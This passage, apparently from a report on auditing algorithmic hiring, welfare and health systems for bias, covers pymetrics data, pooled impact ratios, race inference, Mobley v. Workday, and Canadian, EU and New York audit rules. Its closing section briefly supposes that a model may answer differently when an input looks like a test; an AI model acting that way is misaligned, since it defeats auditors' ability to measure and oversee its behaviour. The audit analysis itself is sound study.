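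The records also don't measure how well anyone would have done the job, so the researchers cannot tell whether the models chose good employees, or whether another model could have chosen equally well with a smaller gap. In a US discrimination case, their evidence would not settle whether the employer had a valid justification. Results for games may also not apply to software that reads résumés.

The study was possible only because pymetrics agreed to it. The contract gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication and remove confidential information, but no power to block the findings. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problem during that period and have the paper record its efforts. The researchers could not share the data without permission, had access only until the end of 2025, and had to delete the data when the agreement ended. Other researchers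 therefore cannot check the results without the company's help. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

### How pooling hides a gap or creates one

An invented example with two jobs shows how a vendor's overall figures can pass while every job fails.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
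|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75 (White) |
| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.55 (Black) |
| Both jobs | 220 of 400 (55%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.96 (Black) |

The pooled gap in the bottom row has a $z$ of only 0.7, so chance could easily explain it, and an auditor who saw only that row would clear both jobs. But $z$ is 4.4 in favour of Black applicants for job A and 5.1 in favour of White applicants for job B.

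Pooling can also produce a gap that exists at neither job. Suppose that job C selects 80 percent of all applicants and job D selects 20 percent, whatever their race. If 300 White and 100 Black people apply for job C, and 100 White and 300 Black people apply for job D, the pooled selection rates are

$$\frac{240+20}{400} = 0.65 \quad\text{(White)}, \qquad \frac{80+60}{400} = 0.35 \quad\text{(Black)}.$$

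The impact ratio is 0.54, although the two groups have the same selection rate within each job. The whole difference comes from which jobs each group applied for. That may deserve attention, for instance if the employer advertises job C mainly to White people, but the screening model did not cause it.

Even modest pooling of the pymetrics data hid most of the problem. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the positions within each broad occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those averages rest on 8 and 10 positions. The researchers recommend measuring each position separately, as US guidelines do, and point out that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different employers. Measuring positions separately means smaller samples, but an auditor can partly compensate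 by testing each position and reporting how many applications the failing positions receive, as the researchers did.

### The same person at several employers

Because each applicant had a permanent identifier, the researchers could also follow people from one employer to the next. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If four models each rejected 41.8 percent of applicants independently, only about 3 percent of applicants would be rejected by all four. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, were rejected for all ten.

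Repeated rejection results partly from the system's design. pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for up to 330 days, twelve of the games are the same for every position, and 42 models served more than one employer. Someone whose style of play suits none of these models can therefore be rejected for several jobs because of one set of games. No law protects a style of play, but its effect on decisions may be as hidden as the effect of race.

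For comparison, the researchers analysed the callbacks from Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious résumés, and found that the rejections were consistent with employers deciding independently. They see this as a sign that relying on one vendor makes rejections cluster. However, the comparison is flawed because Kline's team designed its résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in ability. A weak applicant may be turned down repeatedly even by employers who decide independently.

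The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which is possible because the models always give the same score to the same games. Each of the 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the simulation limited people to positions similar to those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

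### When nobody recorded race

Many organisations never ask applicants about race, and some are not allowed to. Auditors in the United States often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The census publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of each neighbourhood, and a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding combines the two. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $a$, the probability of belonging to race $r$ is

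$$P(r \mid s,a) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r)}{\sum_{q} P(q \mid s)\,P(a \mid q)},$$

where $q$ runs over all the racial groups. Suppose that 40 percent of people with a surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and that an applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 0.67.$$

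The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood. It also treats applicants as typical of the people who share their surname and neighbourhood, though they may not be.

Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose that a model selects 50 percent of White applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.70. The groups are the same size, and the auditor mislabels a random fifth of each. The selection rates for the labelled groups are then

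$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.38 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.47.$$

The apparent ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows the error rates can solve for the true selection rates, which are 0.35 and 0.50. To learn the error rates, the auditor can ask a sample of applicants to state their race and compare their answers with the guessed races.

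That correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. White people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods are among the most likely to be mislabelled as Black. If the model marks down applicants from those neighbourhoods, it will also reject more of these mislabelled white people, and the audit will overstate the racial gap. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites work by Kallus and others which found that inferred groups are unreliable for measuring disparities. The pymetrics records contained no names, and Bommasani's team used only applicants' self-reported race.

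A first name can suggest sex, and a graduation date can suggest age, but little on an ordinary application indicates a disability. Asking a random sample of applicants about these traits is often a better use of an auditor's effort than inferring them, provided enough applicants reply.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

To compare error rates, an auditor has to know how each decision turned out. But a lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them.

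Suppose a lender approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants from one group, and 540 of the 600 repay. Its records do not show how many of the other 400 would have repaid. If none of them would have, the lender turned away no reliable borrowers. If all of them would have, it turned away 400 of 940, or 43 percent. The same uncertainty applies to every other group, so an auditor may be unable to tell which group's reliable borrowers the lender refuses most often.

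One response is to compare only the people who were approved. If approved borrowers from group B repay more often than those from group A, the lender may have set a higher bar for group B. But averages can mislead. A lender might approve anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. If half of group A's approved borrowers have an 80 percent chance and half have a 98 percent chance, 89 percent will repay on average. If everyone approved in group B has an 82 percent chance, group A would seem to have faced a higher bar, although the bar was the same for both. When the records include scores, an auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing people who only just passed.

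A lender can also approve a few refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 24 repay, about 60 percent of the refused group (240 people) would probably have repaid. The lender would then have turned away 240 of 780 reliable borrowers, or 31 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 25 to 36 percent, much narrower than the original range of 0 to 43. The experiment costs the lender 16 bad loans, and few employers would hire rejected applicants at random.

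Where officials make the final decision and receive cases at random, an auditor may be able to use differences in their strictness instead. Lenient officials approve some applicants whom strict officials would refuse, as well as those whom strict officials would approve, so the outcomes provide evidence about both groups. The method needs many officials and provides no evidence about applicants whom every official would refuse.

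### When the recorded outcome is biased

A complete record of outcomes can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. For example, US hospitals used software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the software's scores, medical records and insurance records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital.

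The software estimated how much each patient's care would cost. The researchers checked its calibration, which means asking whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. If $Y$ is the outcome and $x$ is a score, calibration for two groups requires

$$E[Y \mid x, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid x, \text{White}].$$

The software predicted cost well, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But it failed as a measure of health. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

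This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When they worked with the software's developer to predict a combination of health and cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84 percent.

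An auditor who had tested only the outcome the software was built to predict would have found nothing wrong. To find this kind of bias, an auditor can compare the scores with a second outcome, preferably one from a different process. Obermeyer's team looked at recorded diagnoses and at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. No such measure is perfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses and tests.

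An auditor has to find out what a recorded outcome measures before treating a wrong prediction as the model's error. For example, a model that predicts reoffending usually learns from arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A hiring model that learns from current employees, as pymetrics' models do, may reproduce whatever preferences the employer had when it hired them.

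### What restricted data do to an audit

Organisations that agree to share records often withhold some to protect privacy or commercial secrets. Zaccour and colleagues describe three common levels of access.

| What the auditor receives | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | A Dutch human rights body's 2021 investigation of software that looked for fraud in childcare benefits |
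| Records of individuals, with the model's outputs | The news organisation ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, using a public-records request |
| Records of individuals, without the outputs, plus a description of the model | A French digital-rights group's 2023 audit of fraud detection in family benefits was similar, but had to use invented people |

To measure how such limits affect an audit, the researchers trained models on two public datasets. The first covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the models predicted who would reoffend within three years. The second covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the models predicted who had public health insurance. They measured the racial gap with the full audit data, then degraded the data and checked how often their conclusion changed.

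Small samples made the audit estimates much less reliable. When the auditor received 70 percent fewer records, the share of estimates that fell within the original confidence interval dropped from 100 to 68 percent. In one case, the true gap was 7 percentage points against Black people, but more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25 percent of samples of 500.

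Those rates are higher than sampling error alone should produce. By the usual formula, a 7-point gap in the parole data would reverse in only about 1 percent of samples of 1,000. The simulations also retrained the model on 100 different divisions of the data and resampled each set of records, which probably accounts for much of the extra variation. An auditor who examines one fixed model may therefore get somewhat steadier results, but would still need a large sample to measure a small gap.

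Missing inputs matter when the auditor has to run the model on the records or rebuild it. The researchers removed inputs one at a time, starting with the least important. Losing minor inputs had little effect, but losing a single important one could change the conclusion. Auditors who had to rebuild the model also needed more data, because they used 70 percent of it for training, leaving only 30 percent to measure the gap. In the parole case, they needed about 160 percent more records to match the original audit in most runs.

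Estimates based on counts for each group were much more reliable, even when the counts contained deliberate errors. In differential privacy, the data holder adds random noise to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. A parameter, $\varepsilon$, controls the amount of noise, which had an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ in these simulations. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a count of 70 would typically be off by about 2, and at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ by about 20. With 1,000 people, the estimates were reliable when $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.5. With more than 5,000, they could be reliable even at 0.05.

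An auditor might therefore learn more from noisy counts based on everyone than from the full records of a few hundred people. But the auditor has to trust the organisation to count correctly, and can examine only the groupings it chose. A vendor could satisfy the request with counts by race pooled across jobs, which would hide both gaps in the example of jobs A and B. An auditor with only counts should ask for them separately for each job and each configuration of the software, and then include the noise from many small tables in the list of uncertainties.

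### Opening records through the courts

A court can require a company to hand over records that it would not share voluntarily. In a US lawsuit, this happens during discovery, when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and subpoena outsiders. The most prominent test of this approach for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected each time. Some plaintiffs received rejections within hours. The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* mentions one that reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.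 The timing suggests automation, but does not show which rule or model produced the rejection. The plaintiffs also argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on Mobley's résumé, could have acted as a proxy for race.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. She also ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its tools. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, a step for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar". In June 2026 the court also kept claims under California law in the case, according to Hoff's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records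 that in July the company failed to get permission to appeal immediately on the age claims.

The plaintiffs have had mixed success obtaining evidence. In 2025 the court told Workday to plan how it would identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features. But in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order the company to produce its own bias tests or its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

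The plaintiffs could not get the applicant data for a different reason. Under Workday's contract, each customer owns its own content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the court found that Workday did not control the records. Yet some employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to find a solution and ordered Workday to produce its federal filings on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

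The ruling on privilege may make future bias tests harder for outsiders to see. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises companies, recommend that employers have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. A company that follows this advice can still find and fix a problem, but rejected applicants may never learn the test results.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people, that each employer switches on and configures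 the features, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused any gap. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail and people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected, whichever software the employer used. By the plaintiffs' figures, more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 led to about 27 million offers, so more than nine in ten applications led to no offer.

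A better test would compare all applicants' selection rates before and after employers enabled a feature. Suppose that the gap between White and Black applicants grew from 3 to 9 percentage points at employers that enabled it, and from 3 to 4 points over the same period at employers that did not. If the gap would otherwise have changed equally at both groups of employers, the feature would account for about 5 of the 6 extra points. This calculation needs records from hundreds of companies, including the applicants' race and the date each company changed its settings.

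The dispute over classes is also about how finely to divide the data. Adverse impact in the pymetrics records appeared only when each position was analyzed separately, and Workday argues that its responsibility can likewise be judged only job by job. If the court agrees, applicants may have to bring many separate cases, each with fewer people and less statistical power. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

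## Impact assessments and mandatory bias audits

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may harm and how, usually written by the system's developer or user. It is meant to be done before anyone complains, unlike a lawsuit, which can open a company's records only after a complaint. The author has to explain what the system is for, whom it affects, which harms count, what data it uses and who is accountable for the result.

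Tests of a model's outputs cannot answer most of those questions. A paired test may show that a benefits model flags foreign names more often, but not whether the agency should be scoring applicants or what happens to someone flagged by mistake. Questions about data can also expose a bias that a test would miss. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs accurately, but spending is a poor measure of illness. An assessor who asked what the score was supposed to represent might have noticed this before the hospital used it to rank patients.

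Canada and the European Union require impact assessments. Some laws, such as New York City's, instead require a bias audit, in which an auditor measures how a system treats different groups.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to assess every new automated decision system since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The rule covers both systems that assist an official and those that decide alone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The table shows the risk questions.

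| Area | What the department describes | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why it wants to automate; whether the system serves disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use, how it uses protected traits | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
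| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they are reversible; performance for different groups | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Sources, personal information, security, steps to reduce bias | 16 | 55 |

Suppose a department wants a model to sort applications for a disability benefit into those that an official can approve quickly and those that need investigation. To answer the project questions, the department must explain why it wants to automate the sorting and record that the applicants have disabilities. For the next two areas, it names the official in charge and the supplier, and states whether the model will keep learning from new cases. For the impact questions, which come closest to a test for bias, it must consider how long a wrongly delayed applicant might go without income, and how well the model works for people with several traits at once, such as older women with disabilities.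 The data questions cover the medical and financial records that the model would use.

The mitigation questions ask what the department has done about these risks. Four concern consultation, and the other 37 cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including whether applicants can challenge a decision.

If $R$ is the risk score and $M$ is the mitigation score, the final score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \ge 0.8 \times 77 = 61.6,\\ R & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

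The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25 percent, level II to 50, level III to 75 and level IV to 100. A risk score of 90 would put the benefits model at 53 percent, or level III. If the department also scored 62 for mitigation, the final score would fall to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is level II.

The level determines what the department must do next. The table gives some of the requirements in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

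| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

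If its mitigation score rose from 61 to 62, the department would therefore no longer need a human to make each final decision or need its head's approval. An update in June 2025 strengthened the rules on testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

Canadian federal departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final version. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used in employment insurance is 20 pages long. At the system's impact level, the department did not need to train staff or get special approval, but it had to publish a plain-language explanation of the main factors behind the system's decisions.

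### What the score leaves out

The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If two departments have identical systems and one finds that its system performs poorly for older women, that finding may add points to its score. The other department, which never checks, adds as few points as possible and may end up with lighter duties. This is backwards for hidden bias, which is dangerous because it is unknown. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

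The deduction for mitigation has a similar weakness. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department can score zero for it and still qualify. The points are also a matter of judgement. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* says that officials set the value of each question by its importance relative to the others, and warns that people can expect too much of such measurements.

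The directive partly makes up for these gaps with duties that apply at every level. Departments must have processes to test their data and models for unintended bias before launch, and to monitor outcomes afterwards. When a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to examine and test it, and to let outside reviewers do so, if an audit, investigation or court case requires it. A rejected applicant or an academic tester would rarely get such access.

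It is harder to establish whether departments fulfil these duties. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department sign a statement of compliance before a system goes live. One stated aim was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat could not assume departments were complying.

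### The European assessment

The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), a provision of the EU AI Act, has no points or levels. Before first using a high-risk system, an organisation must describe

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they may suffer;
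- how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation then reports the results to the authority that supervises AI products in its country. The assessment does not have to include a bias test, although the Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias.

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, even though the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Most applicants in the hiring experiments described earlier would therefore have had no such assessment to rely on.

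In July 2026 the European Union postponed the start of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same amendment lets organisations reuse parts of the data-protection assessments they already write, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool. This will save work, but a privacy assessment may contain little information about whether a model treats two groups differently.

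Two other changes may do more to uncover bias. Developers of high-risk systems are allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they cannot detect or correct bias without it. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documents through the supervisory authority, which can demand them from the developer or user.

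### How New York's law produces impact ratios

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers need one every year for software that makes or substantially assists decisions about whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains what the audit must contain.

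1. The auditor obtains records of how the software treated real applicants, including their sex and race.
2. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.
3. The auditor calculates the impact ratios from these rates.
4. The auditor does this for sex, for race, and for each combination of the two.
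5. The employer publishes the rates and ratios, the number of people in each group, and the number whose sex or race is unknown.

Comparing how often men and women score above the median is a poor way to audit software that selects only a few people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

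The city doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio, although other laws still forbid discrimination. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. They are not allowed to guess race from names and addresses, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves more people in the unknown category.

### Pooled data and missing people

An audit can combine records from several employers that use the same software, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it gave the auditor its own records, or if it is using the software for the first time. The guidance sets no minimum contribution, so an employer with 200 applications could add them to a pool of 500,000 and publish ratios in which its own applicants count for 0.04 percent. Even if its settings disadvantaged every woman who applied, the published figures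 would hardly change. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics data passed the four-fifths rule when pooled, even though individual positions failed.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Some reports from different employers contained many identical figures, apparently from one underlying analysis. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. For 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

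If an employer has too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and others used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores cannot reveal bias in the software because the software did not produce them.

The researchers found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for race or for a combination of race and sex. Some of these low ratios are probably due to chance, since many of the groups are small and the city does not require a significance test for each ratio. The finding therefore does not mean that half the tools are biased. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations. If each had an independent 4 percent chance of falling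 below 0.8, about 61 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

A ratio above 0.8 is not reassuring either when many applicants are missing from the calculation. Race or sex was unknown for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and in several of them for far more people than it was known. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom $k$ succeeded, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate $s$ satisfies

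$$\frac{k}{a+x} \le s \le \frac{k+x}{a+x}.$$

Both bounds on a racial group's impact ratio assume that every applicant of unknown race belongs to that group. The lower bound assumes that none of these applicants were selected, and the upper bound that all of them were. Suppose that 90 of 200 known Black applicants were selected, that the most selected group has a selection rate of 50 percent, and that the race of 60 applicants is unknown. The published impact ratio, which leaves out those 60, is 0.90, but the true one could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15 if the other group's rate stays the same.

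By this method, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Auditors could narrow the bounds by publishing how many of the unknown applicants succeeded. If 27 of the 60 did, the worst case is that all 33 who failed are Black and none of the 27 are. Black applicants' selection rate would then be 90/233, and the ratio would be 0.77 instead of 0.69. Auditors already have this number, so reporting it would take almost no extra work.

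### Who complied

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters will merely consider the score does not have to publish an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

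DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" over the two years to June 2025. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. The city relied on complaints to uncover violations, but 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

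An annual audit should also show whether a tool is getting better or worse. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. Some employers erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, with a version number for each tool and a standard format that software can read.

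### Colorado and federal policy

Colorado planned to require more than New York. Its 2024 AI law would have made developers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and would have required annual impact assessments. The law never took effect. Legislators tried for two years to revise it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026.

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies still have to keep records and tell people when they use AI in important decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that the duties apply when software "materially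 influences" such a decision. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. A rejected applicant may learn that a model was involved, but without a required assessment or audit, nobody has to check whether the model treats groups differently.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the Justice Department's opinion against the *Uniform Guidelines* followed in June 2026. Private plaintiffs and state officials are therefore now more likely than federal agencies to take an interest in a low impact ratio, which gives employers a reason to keep voluntary audits confidential.

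### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did far more than these laws require, and its experience is a good test of whether careful assessment finds hidden bias. The city wanted to use a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint 2025 investigation. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

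| Stage | What the city found |
|---|---|
| Test on past cases | The model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others |
| Test after correction | That gap had largely disappeared |
| Live pilot in 2023 | The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation |

The city then abandoned the model.

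The developers made the correction by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In a common version of this method, a case from group $g$ with outcome $y$ has the weight

$$w = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, and investigators found problems in 240 of the 400 cases involving foreign nationals and 240 of the 600 involving Dutch nationals. The weight for a foreign national with a problem is 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.8, and for a Dutch national with a problem it is 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 1.2. After weighting, both groups have the same rate of problems, 48 percent, so the model is less likely to treat foreign nationality, or a proxy for it, as a warning sign.

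Such weights balance only the past cases. New applicants may differ from the people whom caseworkers chose to investigate before, and correcting for nationality does not prevent a gap between men and women. A pilot also involves fewer people than the historical records, so part of a new gap may be due to chance. Whatever its cause, an assessment that ended before the pilot would have missed the new gap and recorded only the bias that the city had found and fixed.

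The city found the bias at each stage by measuring it. The assessment mattered because it gave the city a reason to measure, and to stop when the results were poor. The welfare recipients' council had asked whether the city should use such a model at all, a question that measuring error rates could not have answered.

### The developer as its own assessor

The main argument for impact assessments is that developers know things that outsiders cannot discover with queries, such as which outcome they trained the model to predict, which data they rejected and which groups they never tested. Developers can also fix a fault in the design more easily before launch. A tester who finds it a year later may have to persuade the company to replace a product that its customers already use.

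In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that regulators have to leave developers some discretion because only developers have the necessary information and expertise, and that developers will tend to use this discretion to limit their costs and legal liability. He still considers assessments worthwhile, partly because regulators can learn from the documents how companies build these systems and then write better rules. For that to happen, somebody outside the company must be able to read the documents.

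*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the research institute Data & Society, points out that the impacts an assessment measures, such as a difference in error rates, are only proxies for the harms people suffer. If developers alone choose the impacts, even honest ones may pick those that are easy to measure and miss what matters to the people affected. The report argues that those people should help decide what to measure, and that an outside body must be able to judge the assessment and demand changes.

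An independent audit still leaves room for discretion. New York's rules exclude auditors who work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not approve auditors, and a vendor can arrange the audit of its own product. Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide what access to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. An auditor could therefore try several periods and report the one with the best ratios, producing a favourable result without falsifying any numbers.

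Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look fairer than the evidence warrants. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit had used only test data. They also found that another auditor had declared that tools "passed" when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which impact ratios cannot establish.

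A regulator could make such claims harder to sustain by requiring the assessor to state, before seeing any results, which groups, jobs and periods the tests will cover, and then to publish every result. Similarly, it could change a questionnaire like Canada's to require the measured gap and its margin of error in place of each question about whether a process exists. Readers would then see a blank wherever a department had not run the test.

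## What outputs alone cannot establish

An assessor who commits to tests in advance and publishes every result can still miss a bias. The inputs that trigger it may be too rare for the tests to include, and a model may answer differently when an input looks like a test. The provider may also change the model after the assessment. Researchers who look inside models have found associations with race that hardly showed up in the models' answers or hiring decisions.

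### Biases with rare triggers

Suppose a screening model treats everyone alike unless an application contains some unusual detail, such as a degree from one small college. If the detail appears in a fraction $p$ of applications, then $n$ random applications all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

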